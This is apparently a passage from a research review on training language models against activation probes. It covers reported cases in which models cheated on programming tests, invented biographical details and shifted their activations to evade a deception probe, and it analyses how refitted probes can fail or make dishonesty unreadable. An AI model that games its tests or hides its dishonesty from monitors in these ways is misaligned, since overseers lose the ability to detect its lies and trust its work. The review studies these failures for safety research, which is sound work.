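The Countdown runs and Wong and colleagues' runs both used β = 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's usual value. The studies scale rewards differently, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but a hundredfold difference probably matters. Developers may also be unwilling to use a much stronger KL penalty. Cundy and Gleave note that recent training of reasoning models uses ever weaker ones, and they doubt that the strength they used is practical for the largest models.

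### An easy honest answer

Under Wong and colleagues' rewards, whether cheating earns more than honest attempts depends partly on how often the model can solve the problems. A cheating answer earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, so a monitor that catches nine in ten reduces the average to 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more if it works. If the monitor also wrongly takes 3 points from a tenth of honest attempts, a model that solves a share s of the problems earns 0.2 + 3s on average. Wong and colleagues observed a solve rate of about 35 per cent when cheating usually breaks out, and at that rate honest attempts earn 1.25 on average, more than cheating. Below 20 per cent, cheating earns more, even with the same monitor.

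They tested this by varying the difficulty of the problems. On the standard set, which the untrained model solved 20 per cent of the time, every unmonitored run ended in cheating. On an easier set, which it solved 49 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, and it started about 70 steps later on average. Monitored runs also cheated less on easier problems.

The most successful probe reward gave the policy an even easier way to be honest. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B answer factual questions at length, while one probe located factual claims and another flagged those that were probably false. The policy then kept, retracted or corrected each flagged claim, and separate reward probes scored the retractions and corrections on a frozen copy of the model. A retraction only had to state what was wrong and express uncertainty, so the policy could earn reward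 even when it could not supply the right answer. Prasad and colleagues adjusted the reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40, so that the policy would still learn to correct claims when it could.

The trained system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. That figure includes help from the probes after training, because the system sampled 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose one. It has three parts:

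- 10 points came from the policy itself making fewer false claims.
- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections resolving the errors they addressed.

Only the first part shows what the policy does without help. The original model produced roughly 31 per cent fewer hallucinations when given the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so the reward training accounts for perhaps half of the total reduction.

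The gain doesn't seem to come from saying less. Without inserted corrections, the trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. A language model that compared their answers had no clear preference. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the labels for the probes and the final count of hallucinations. If the reward probes had learned one of Gemini's mistakes, a policy that exploited it would have looked more truthful. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

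The probes that flag false claims also worked moderately well on the trained policy's own activations. Of the claims they flagged, 85 to 88 per cent were false, and they caught 56 to 61 per cent of all false claims. Since these probes were never part of the reward, this result tests how well they handle ordinary drift in the policy's activations.

Wong and colleagues had much less success with a similar property. They rewarded Qwen3-4B for writing biographies that were detailed, correct and well written, and gave detail double weight. The model learned to invent details. A penalty from a hallucination probe made no difference, and a version with several improvements reduced the invention by only 9 points. The probe was weaker than Prasad and colleagues' probes, with an AUROC of 0.68, and it caught only about 30 per cent of the invented biographies that appeared in training. The model also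 received reward for claims, whether true or false, and none for admitting ignorance.

### What happened to the activations

A probe score used only as a number in the reward puts no direct pressure on the activations, but Wong and colleagues found that the indirect effects can be large. Their probe read the activations of the policy as it trained, and no gradient passed through the probe. They then ran the original model and the trained policy on the same text and compared the probe's scores. In the runs with the deception probe, the trained policy scored 0.24 lower on average than the original model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

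The policy consistently learned to cheat first, in ways that the probe missed even on the original model's activations. Its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. The shift was concentrated at layer 22, which the probe read, and at nearby layer 18. Layer 9 did not shift, and layers 27 and 35 shifted slightly in the opposite direction.

Ordinary drift probably doesn't explain the shift, because the shift depended on how the probe was used in training. It didn't occur when Wong and colleagues discarded the flagged answers instead of penalising them, and it was larger when the penalty made up more of the reward. They conclude that a penalty is enough for a policy to learn to evade a probe through its activations.

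This is consistent with the mathematics, which allows indirect effects on the activations, but it means that detaching the probe is a poor guarantee in practice. Discarding flagged answers didn't fully solve the problem either, because the policy still learned to cheat through its text.

Penalties from a better probe suppressed cheating but didn't always prevent the activations from shifting. Wong and colleagues fitted this probe to answers from three earlier runs that had ended in cheating, and its AUROC was 0.98. When they repeated those three runs exactly, the activations didn't shift, but in seven runs with new random seeds the probe's score fell by 0.32. A policy can therefore improve while the probe that trained it becomes less reliable. The test used easier problems, some of which had also supplied the probe's training data, so the probe may do less well elsewhere.

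Heavy penalties caused a different failure. When the deduction rose in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty, such as a program that only printed a greeting.

Wong and colleagues used nonlinear probes, small neural networks that can focus on particular tokens, partly because simpler probes did worse in early trials. Linear probes on the last token or on the average activation were sensitive to answer length, and the policy could evade them as its answers grew longer.

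### Why the results differ

| Study | Activations the probe read | What else the reward paid for | Honest way to earn reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, probe alone | recent copies of the policy | nothing | solve more puzzles | higher score, lower accuracy |
| Prasad and colleagues | the original model's | legibility and relevance | retract or correct a claim | fewer hallucinations |
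| Cundy and Gleave | the original model's, for labelling only | lies that the probe missed | tell the truth | honest or dishonest, depending on detection rate, β and algorithm |
| Wong and colleagues, programming | the live policy's | passing tests, by any means | solve more problems | mostly cheating with a simple probe penalty |

The frozen copy alone doesn't explain Prasad and colleagues' success. Cundy and Gleave's probe never read the trained policy either, yet some of their policies lied in nine out of ten replies. A frozen copy can't prevent misleading text, which was also the main problem in the Countdown runs and the first to appear in Wong and colleagues' runs.

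How easy the honest alternative was, and how well it was rewarded, explains more of the difference between these results. Retracting a claim is easy, and nothing in Prasad and colleagues' reward favoured a false claim over a true one. In Cundy and Gleave's study, telling the truth was also easy, but an undetected lie received twice the reward. In the programming runs, cheating received the same reward as a correct solution and was far easier for a model that could solve only a fifth of the problems.

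The model in run B could have learned to solve more puzzles, though, and no other reward favored a different behavior, but using a stock phrase was even easier. Prasad and colleagues' ratings for legibility and relevance may have prevented some tricks of this kind, while the Countdown reward had no such check.

Comparisons within each study are stronger evidence than comparisons between studies, which differ in model, task, probe and length of training all at once. Cundy and Gleave changed the detection rate, the KL penalty and the algorithm one at a time, and Wong and colleagues did the same with problem difficulty and penalty size. Nobody has yet run the Countdown experiment with a copy that stays frozen throughout, or trained Prasad and colleagues' policy for several thousand steps instead of 360. The longer training run would be especially informative because the policy's rate of successful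 corrections was still rising when training stopped.

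## Whether refitting keeps the probe on target

A policy that learns which bad answers a frozen probe misses can keep giving those answers for the rest of the run. Refitting should stop this, because each new fit corrects the errors that the policy has found so far. But the policy then adapts to the new probe, so the reward is useful only if refitting keeps up with the policy's changes. Most of the theory about models trained against each other in this way comes from image generation.

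### Two networks trained against each other

In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks against each other, a pair known as a GAN. The generator turns random noise into artificial examples, such as pictures, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. The discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones while the generator learns to make it fail.

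For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an example x the probability

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is how common x is in the real data and p_g(x) is how common it is among the generator's outputs. If one kind of picture makes up 3 per cent of the real data and 1 per cent of the generated data, D* is 0.75, and the generator gains by producing more of it. Against a discriminator that is always optimal, the generator does best by reproducing the real data exactly. D* is then 0.5 for every example, so the discriminator can only guess.

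This result assumes that each player can adjust its outputs directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that the game converges under that assumption. Real training takes small steps in the weights of two networks and can behave very differently.

### The game with one number per player

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two numbers, θ and ψ. All the real data are at 0, the generator puts all its data at θ, and the discriminator scores a point x as ψ·x. The generator is trained to lower f(ψθ), where f is an increasing function, and the discriminator is trained to raise it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

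The same equations describe a refitted probe. Let θ be the gap between a policy's average activations on bad and good behaviour, measured along one direction, and let ψ be the probe's weight on that direction. The probe's average score is then ψθ higher for bad behaviour than for good. Policy steps lower this difference, while probe steps raise it. Assume for now that the reward acts on the activations, as it does with a direct gradient. With f(t) = t and a step size of 0.1, each policy step subtracts 0.1ψ from θ, and each probe step adds 0.1θ to ψ.

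| Step | Frozen probe (ψ = 1): gap | Small updates: gap | Small updates: probe weight | Full refit (ψ = θ): gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 20 | −1.00 | −0.45 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| 50 | −4.00 | 0.34 | −1.24 | 0.005 |

With the probe frozen at ψ = 1, the gap between its scores for good and bad behaviour closes in ten steps and then reverses, so by step 20 bad behaviour scores lower than good and earns more reward. The activations for the two are then as far apart as they were at the start, and a fresh probe with a weight of −1 would separate them.

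If the policy and the probe start from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 and take small steps at the same time, they circle the equilibrium. The probe's weight grows while the gap is positive, so it is near its peak of about 1.08 when the gap reaches zero at around step 16. The policy therefore keeps pushing the gap below zero. The probe's weight then falls but stays positive until step 32, and until then the probe ranks bad and good behaviour the wrong way round. The same thing then happens with the signs reversed, so the probe is wrong for half of each full circle, which takes about 63 steps.

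The circle also widens, because each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √1.01, or by 1.64 over 100 steps. Smaller steps only slow the widening. Mescheder and colleagues proved that even with infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the players circle forever without getting closer to equilibrium. A loss that compares real and generated examples in pairs produces the same updates in this game, according to *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025).

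A full refit, which sets ψ = θ before every policy step, does much better. Each policy step then removes a tenth of the remaining gap, leaving a gap of 0.005 after 50 steps, and the probe never has the wrong sign.

### Damping and speed

The full refit works partly because it limits the probe's weight. With the objective ψθ alone, the probe has no best weight, since a larger weight is always better when the gap is positive. Subtracting a penalty of ψ²/2 from the objective makes ψ = θ the best weight.

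Mescheder and colleagues studied penalties of the form (γ/2)ψ², which resemble the weight penalties common in logistic regression. They proved that with any positive γ, the game converges to its equilibrium from nearby starting points if the steps are small enough. In the example with small simultaneous updates, γ = 1 turns the widening circle into a shrinking spiral, and after 100 steps the pair is within 0.008 of the origin. The probe still has the wrong sign during part of the spiral. At γ = 2 the circling stops, and the gap shrinks to zero without reversing.

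Random noise in the data can have the same effect. When the two classes overlap, a large weight helps a logistic classifier less, because it also increases the loss on misclassified examples. Activations vary from one text to the next, so a real probe probably gets some damping without any explicit penalty.

A faster probe doesn't help much without damping. Mescheder and colleagues gave the discriminator a higher learning rate, and the plain game still didn't converge. Taking several probe steps for every policy step makes the players circle faster. In the example here, more than 400 probe steps per policy step would make the game diverge, even if the players took turns.

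With damping, a faster probe helps a great deal. If γ is 1 and the probe learns four times as fast as the policy, the gap no longer reverses. If it learns ten times as fast, its weight equals the gap from one step earlier, which is almost a full refit.

### How long the probe can wait

Refitting takes time, so a developer may refit only once every m policy steps. If each refit sets ψ = θ and the probe then stays fixed, the policy subtracts the same amount m times, which multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1m between one refit and the next.

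Refitting every five steps halves the gap each time. With an interval of 15 steps, the gap passes zero and ends at half its former size with the opposite sign. It still shrinks with each refit, but the probe has the wrong sign at the end of every interval. At 20 steps the gap changes sign without shrinking, and at 25 it grows by half each time. The result depends on how far the policy moves between refits, so halving its learning rate would allow intervals twice as long.

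*DIAL* (2025), which trains a model to simulate human users in conversation, retrains its discriminator only at long intervals because continuous retraining would take a lot of compute. The discriminator ranks alternative messages once per round, and the simulator then learns from those fixed pairs through direct preference optimisation. *DIAL* argues that working in rounds prevents reward hacking. In the one-number game, this is true only if the policy moves a short distance in each round. Fixed pairs may help keep that distance short. Cundy and Gleave also found less lying when the policy learned from fixed pairs than when it explored.

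At the other extreme, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained its single linear probe for 2,000 steps after every policy update, and its harmfulness runs had only 50 policy updates. Fitting a new probe from scratch each time gave similar results to continuing from the old weights, and both reduced harmful behaviour more than a frozen probe did. The study didn't compare different refitting intervals, so its results don't show how much of this retraining was necessary.

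The refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original directions, so the first probe's weights would have been a poor predictor of the last one's. Some of the rotation may have causes other than changes in the policy. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two classes, and a probe may shift between them as it keeps training.

### Where the analogy breaks

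A GAN has succeeded when its discriminator can only guess, because the generated data then match the real data. But when a probe can only guess, the policy may have stopped behaving badly, or it may behave as badly as before with activations that no longer show it. The one-number game includes only the second possibility, since θ measures the gap between activations and nothing in the game represents how often the policy misbehaves. In this game, a full refit that drives θ to zero therefore erases the property from the activations without improving the policy. Gradient reversal deliberately uses much the same contest to remove unwanted information from a network.

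Adding behaviour to the game shows what decides between the two outcomes. Suppose the policy writes bad text with probability p = σ(u), and its average penalty is p·ψθ. It can reduce the penalty by lowering u, which makes bad text rarer, or by lowering θ, which makes bad text harder to recognise. With a full refit at every step, the gradient on θ is pθ and the gradient on u is p(1 − p)θ². If the steps are small and both change at the same rate, the quantity

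ln(p / (1 − p)) + 1 / (1 − p)

falls by half the square of the starting gap by the time the gap has closed. Starting from p = 0.4 and a gap of 1, the chance of bad text falls only to about 33 per cent before the probe has nothing left to read. Starting from a gap of 3, it falls to about 1.4 per cent.

A wide gap therefore gives the behaviour more time to change. The exact figures assume equal rates, and a policy that needs the distinction for its task would lose it more slowly. If the probe's score enters as a plain number, the reward puts no direct pressure on θ, so p can keep falling. Refitting then mainly corrects for drift and for the indirect shifts that Wong and colleagues observed.

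The analogy is also too pessimistic in one respect. A GAN in its simplest form is a zero-sum game, where whatever helps one player hurts the other, but a probe and a policy could both do well at once. The probe's labels come from outside the game, and developers may fit it to different text from the text they penalise. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the probe learned from a fixed set of labelled completions, while the penalty applied to whatever the policy had just written. If the policy wrote only harmless answers but still represented the stored harmful completions differently from the harmless ones, the penalty would be low and the probe would be accurate.

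The two losses would also be low if the policy wrote kinds of harmful answers that the stored text didn't include. A developer who watched only the training curves couldn't tell these cases apart.

### Imitation learning with a refitted discriminator

The closest working relative of a refitted probe reward comes from robotics. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted a policy to copy an expert from a few recorded demonstrations, without a reward function. Their discriminator estimates the probability that a situation and the action taken in it came from the learner rather than the expert. Each round has three steps:

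1. The learner acts in the simulated environment.
2. The discriminator takes one training step on the learner's new actions and the expert's recorded ones.
3. The learner takes a policy-gradient step, with the logarithm of the discriminator's output as the cost of each action.

In the third step, a limit on KL divergence keeps the policy close to its previous version, which also prevents it from changing much before the discriminator is updated again.

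Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, and the learner almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid figure, the learner matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. A learner can therefore acquire a difficult skill even when its reward keeps changing throughout training.

The discriminator takes actions as input, not hidden states, so the learner can fool it only by acting more like the expert. A policy that fools a probe by changing its activations may still act as it did before, which is the main reason the result doesn't carry over directly to probes.

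They also compare their discriminator with simpler ones from earlier methods, which scored each action with a weighted sum of fixed features. If the weight vector can have a length of at most 1, the best weights point along the difference between the learner's average features and the expert's, and the learner's loss is the length of that difference. A learner that matches the expert's averages therefore has zero loss, even if its behaviour differs in other ways. On one task, controlling a simulated ant, policies trained by two of these earlier methods did worse than choosing actions at random.

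Similarly, even a perfectly refitted linear probe fails when bad and good behaviour have equal average activations.

#### Language models

Several groups have applied this method to language models, and one compared fixed and refitted discriminators. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only the text it produced. The discriminator started as a copy of the student with an added output that scores each answer. It learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answer to a prompt above the student's, and the score it gave the student's answer was the student's reward.

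The fixed discriminator was trained on a frozen student's answers for two passes through the data, then kept unchanged while the student trained. After about 300 steps, the student's answers became far too long, reaching up to 1,300 tokens. With a discriminator that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, with no observed reward hacking. This is good evidence that refitting can remove a large, visible exploit, but weaker evidence about subtle ones, because the main sign of trouble in the comparison was length.

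Preparing the discriminator before the main training also mattered. The students scored 50.8 on the main test when both networks had a preparatory round of training, but 49.0 when the discriminator had none, slightly below the 49.2 from imitating the teacher's answers alone. A poor initial reward can apparently do damage that later refitting doesn't repair.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a refitted discriminator detected cheating during training. The model solved a version of the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. It had to return a solution file and an unchanged test file, but could cheat by editing the tests. The reward multiplied the test result by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. With this reward, cheating rose at around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. The combined method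 ended with cheating in 1 per cent of answers, compared with over 96 per cent when the model was trained on the test result alone, even with a KL penalty.

Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it became common. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the brief rise. It also implies that a refitted scorer detects a trick only after the policy has used it often enough to appear in the refit data, so the scorer might never detect a rare form of deception.

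#### Too many updates or too few

These studies disagree about how often to update the discriminator. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one update per policy step leaves it undertrained and open to reward hacking, so it uses several. Damani and colleagues update theirs only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below 80 per cent. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a model to play chords along with a musician, updates its discriminator only when the model's recent outputs have been convincing enough to earn a high reward. It reports that with more frequent updates, the constantly changing reward makes training unstable.

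One reason for holding back applies much less to probes. A discriminator that always distinguishes machine text from human text gives every machine answer a low score, which leaves the policy little to learn from. A dishonesty probe separates the policy's lies from its honest answers, so even a perfect probe would provide a useful reward as long as the policy produced both.

### What to refit on

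The training code can label a GAN discriminator's examples automatically, because it takes each one from either the data or the generator. There is no automatic way to tell whether a policy's latest answer is a lie, so choosing refit data is harder for probes than for any of the discriminators above.

The refitting method that takes the least work is to pass old labelled text through the new policy. This accounts for changes in the network but leaves out anything the policy has since learned to write. In the harmfulness runs of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the labelled completions came from a public collection and the policy trained on prompts from a different one, so the probe was never refitted on the answers it was scoring.

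A small calculation shows how much this can matter. For equal numbers of bad and good examples, the formula for the best discriminator implies that the best classifier scores a feature of the text by

log(frequency in bad examples / frequency in good examples)

Suppose a careful-sounding caveat appears in 1 per cent of the labelled lies and 2 per cent of the honest answers. Its score is the log of the ratio, log 0.5 or −0.69, which is slight evidence of honesty. If the policy learns to put the caveat in half its lies, refitting on the old text leaves the score unchanged, but refitting on the new lies raises it to log 25, or 3.2. An equal mixture of old and new lies gives 2.5, which is almost as good for catching the new lies and keeps the older kinds in the data.

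New outputs must be labeled, however, and they soon provide too few positive examples. Each policy update in the harmfulness runs used only eight completions of harmful prompts. Even if all eight were harmful, collecting 750 positive examples would take 94 updates, almost twice the length of the run. Harmful completions also become rarer as training succeeds.

The developer could save work by labelling every answer to a harmful prompt as harmful, but the probe would then learn to penalise safe answers to those prompts too. It might end up detecting the topic instead of whether the answer is harmful.

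*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes another disadvantage of refitting only on the newest outputs. If a model stops inventing answers and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator's training data soon contains no invented answers, and it may lose the ability to score them. The model can then go back to inventing answers, a cycle similar to the one in the one-number game.

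Ma and colleagues extended the method of Ye and colleagues by drawing half of each discriminator batch from the student's recent past answers, while keeping the total amount of discriminator training the same. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance only once, compared with six times when it trained on new answers alone. Its lowest accuracy was 46 per cent instead of 41. Quality scores from three language-model judges also rose by 1 to 2 points on average. The drops below chance are consistent with circling, but Ma and colleagues caution that the measurement can't separate changes in the discriminator from changes in the student.

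Old examples also bias the reward towards earlier versions of the policy. Ma and colleagues show that mixing them in lowers the reward's expected error only if it reduces variance by more than the square of the bias it adds. Keeping only recent examples should suit a policy that changes quickly, but it discards examples of old tricks sooner. Damani and colleagues compromise by drawing half their examples from recent outputs and half from a random sample of the whole run.

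| Study | What the scorer reads | Bad or machine-made examples for refitting | When it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon | situations and actions | newest actions | one step per policy step |
| Ye and colleagues | text | newest answers | every policy step |
| Ma and colleagues | text | half newest, half recent | every policy step |
| Damani and colleagues | selected parts or summaries of the text | half recent, half from the whole run | when accuracy falls below 80 per cent |
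| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | the policy's own activations | fixed labelled text | 2,000 steps after every policy update (single linear probe) |

A probe could use the same kind of mixture. A discriminator that reads text can reuse stored answers as they are, but a probe needs the current policy to process each one again, because activations saved 100 updates ago came from an earlier version of the policy.

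A developer who can label only some outputs would learn most from those that the current probe scores as harmless, because any bad answers among them are the ones the reward is reinforcing. The judge that supplies the labels must be able to recognise those answers. If it also labels the new kind of lie as honest, refitting trains the probe to do the same, and the reward for that lie goes up.

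## Whether refitting makes the property unreadable

Refitting can keep a probe accurate only while the activations still contain information that a linear probe can read. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda gives the example of retraining a probe every 100 steps, which he fears would gradually remove that information.

A frozen probe might leave the property more readable than a refitted one would. Suppose the policy's average activations on lies and on honest answers differ by (1, 1), so that either entry is enough to detect lies. A frozen probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first entry. Training with a direct gradient can close or even reverse the gap in that entry, but the probe's gradient has no component along the second entry, so a fresh probe with weights (0, 1) would still work. Refitting would shift the probe's weight to the second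 entry as the first became uninformative, and training would then close that gap too.

Nanda presents his worry as an intuition that needs testing. He says he doesn't know whether training against a frozen probe would stop a new probe from working.

### One wager or many

The commenter who separated three outcomes of probe training saw no reason why the property would be more likely to become unreadable after a first shift than before it, but Nanda thought this risk grows over repeated rounds.

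Both can be right. Suppose that in each round against a newly fitted probe the policy improves with probability a, becomes unreadable with probability c, and otherwise shifts in a way that the next probe can follow. Let c stay the same in every round, as the commenter's argument implies. A developer who freezes the probe plays one round and loses readability with probability c. A developer who keeps refitting until the policy either improves or becomes unreadable loses it with probability

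c / (a + c)

| Chance per round: improves, unreadable | Frozen probe: improves | Frozen probe: unreadable | Refitted probe: improves | Refitted probe: unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1% | 10% | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1%, 1% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0%, 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 100% |

Each round adds to the total risk, although the risk per round never rises. Refitting also makes improvement far more likely in the first two rows, which fits Nanda's concession that refitting would probably make the training more effective. In the last row the policy cannot improve, so more rounds only add risk. After 50 rounds, the probability that the property has become unreadable is about 40 per cent. The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent and that an improved policy stays improved. Neither Nanda nor the commenter estimated a or c.

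The commenter also asked whether recomputing the probe at every step, and passing the gradient through it, would make up for the drawback of refitting. The one-number game partly answers this. After a full refit, the probe's weight equals the gap θ, so the difference in scores is θ². The gradient on the gap is θ if the training code treats the weight as a constant, but 2θ if the gradient also passes through the refit. As the commenter intended, rotating the activations would no longer lower the score, but shrinking the gap would lower it twice as fast. Fixing the length of the probe's weights would remove the extra pressure to shrink the gap, but the original pressure would remain.

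### Gradient reversal

Some researchers have trained networks against a constantly updated classifier in order to make information unreadable. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted a network to learn from labelled images in one domain, such as synthetic images, and then work on unlabelled images in another, such as photographs. To do this, they aimed to make the network rely on features that look the same in both domains.

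The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a vector f, a label predictor uses f to predict what the image shows, and a domain classifier uses f to predict which domain the image came from. A gradient reversal layer sits between the extractor and the domain classifier.

1. The extractor computes f, and the reversal layer passes it on unchanged.
2. The label predictor and the domain classifier make their guesses, and the training code computes their losses, L_y and L_d.
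3. The label predictor and the domain classifier each take an ordinary gradient step that lowers their own loss.
4. On the way back to the extractor, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient of L_d by −λ.
5. The extractor's weights θ_f take a step that combines this reversed gradient with the ordinary gradient of L_y.

With a learning rate μ, the extractor's update is

θ_f ← θ_f − μ · (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

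The extractor therefore moves to lower the label predictor's loss and raise the domain classifier's loss, while λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose f is a single number that starts at 2 and that training can adjust directly. The domain classifier estimates the probability of the correct domain as σ(u·f) with u = 1, which gives 0.88. With a learning rate of 1, the classifier's own step raises u to 1.24. An ordinary gradient step would raise f to 2.12 and make the domain easier to recognise, but the reversed gradient with λ = 1 lowers f to 1.88.

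Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended the method and also tested a simpler version that closely resembles a refitted probe. Its domain classifier is a logistic regression on the network's one hidden layer, with the same formula as a linear probe, and it updates at every training step. They tested it on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The network learned to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews in one category, using 2,000 labelled reviews, and had to do the same in another category with 2,000 unlabelled reviews.

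After training, Ganin and colleagues fitted new linear classifiers to half of the resulting features and tested them on the other half. The new classifiers were less accurate at telling the two product categories apart than classifiers fitted to an ordinary network's features. Gradient reversal didn't hurt performance on the task. In 9 of the 12 pairings of categories, the network trained with it was slightly more accurate on the new reviews than the ordinary network, and in one pairing they tied.

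This supports Nanda's worry, because training against a constantly refitted linear classifier did make a property harder for fresh linear classifiers to read. However, the network couldn't change which category a review came from, so it could only make the domain classifier fail by removing traces of the category from its features. A policy trained against a dishonesty probe can also earn reward by no longer lying.

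### What a new classifier can recover

Gradient reversal often removes less information than the training figures suggest. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary, the counterpart of the domain classifier, was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's features, while gradient reversal trained the network to make that prediction less accurate. Each attribute had two balanced groups, so guessing would be right half the time. The race labels were predictions based partly on dialect.

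The adversary's accuracy fell to about chance during training, which suggested that the network's features no longer encoded the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the network and fitted a new classifier to its features, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets. In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0 per cent accuracy and the new classifier with 56.0 per cent. On tweets not used in the earlier training, the new classifier reached 59.7 per cent.

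| Task | Attribute | New classifier, network trained without an adversary | New classifier, network trained with one | Accuracy above 50% that training removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mentions | race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mentions | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mentions | age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

In the gender and age settings, a new classifier could still read most of what a classifier could read before, probably because the adversary had to follow features that kept changing, while the new classifier learned from fixed ones. The same effect appears in the one-number game, where a probe that lags behind the policy can be wrong even when a full refit would be right.

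Elazar and Goldberg tried many ways of strengthening the adversary. Periodically restarting it with new weights didn't help, nor did letting it train for a while before it influenced the network. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped in some settings but not in others. Five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task to 54.8 per cent, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its own task. Some of the surviving information seems to have come from rare words. Tweets that new classifiers consistently labelled correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which they disagreed, and training would have adjusted the features of rarer words less often.

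A refitted probe whose accuracy has fallen to chance is therefore poor evidence that a property has become unreadable. To check, developers would need to stop training and fit a fresh probe. But the recovered accuracy would be little help to an auditor. A classifier that is right 56 per cent of the time is enough to threaten an author's privacy, but it would be nearly useless as a lie detector. The adversaries and new classifiers were small neural networks with a hidden layer, so linear probes might have recovered less.

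### When every linear probe fails

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor does better under any convex loss than the best constant guess, which gives every text the same score, if and only if all the classes have the same average activations. A loss is convex, as the logistic loss used to fit probes is, if the loss on the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their two losses.

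One half of the proof follows from that definition. Replacing a probe's scores within each class by their average can't raise the loss. Because the probe is linear, a class's average score is the score of its average activations. If the average activations are the same for every class, the replacement gives every text the same score, so the original probe can't have done better than a constant guess.

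For the other half, start logistic regression at the best constant guess, which is the share q of positive examples. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is

q(1 − q)(μ₀ − μ₁)

This is zero only if the averages are equal. Otherwise, a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ gives a linear probe that beats the constant guess.

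The theorem also implies that once the average activations for lies and honest answers coincide, fully refitting a linear probe by logistic regression sets its weights to zero. Every output then gets the same score, and no gradient from the probe reaches the activations. Other differences between lies and honest answers can remain, however large, because the probe never penalised them. This gives some support to Nanda's hope that nonlinear probes might still work after linear ones have failed.

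To see how much can remain, let y be −1 for a lie and 1 for an honest answer, let s be a random sign, and let the activations be

h = (s, s·y)

This gives the same four points as the earlier example, where both classes average (0, 0) and no linear probe can decode y. But a nonlinear probe that can multiply the two entries would always be right, because s·s is always 1 and the product is therefore y.

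*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes equal averages over all the data from equal averages within each group of examples that share a task label. Suppose s in the example above is the question's topic, 1 for medicine and −1 for finance. A linear probe fitted to all the answers fails, but one fitted only to the medical answers can read y from the second entry. An auditor should therefore try a separate probe for each topic before concluding that no linear trace is left.

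The other qualification concerns AUROC, which depends on ranking rather than on a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when both classes have the same average activations. Suppose one entry of the activations is always 0 on honest answers, while on lies it equals 1 in 75 per cent of cases and −3 in the rest. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gives the entry no weight. Yet ranking answers by that entry puts a lie above an honest answer in 75 per cent of pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. A different fitting method could therefore find a linear probe that logistic regression misses.

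#### How much has to change

Making the averages equal can require little change to a network. *LEACE* gives a formula that does this while changing the activations as little as possible. The formula rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the label, and then undoes the rescaling. For a property with two classes, this removes at most one direction out of thousands.

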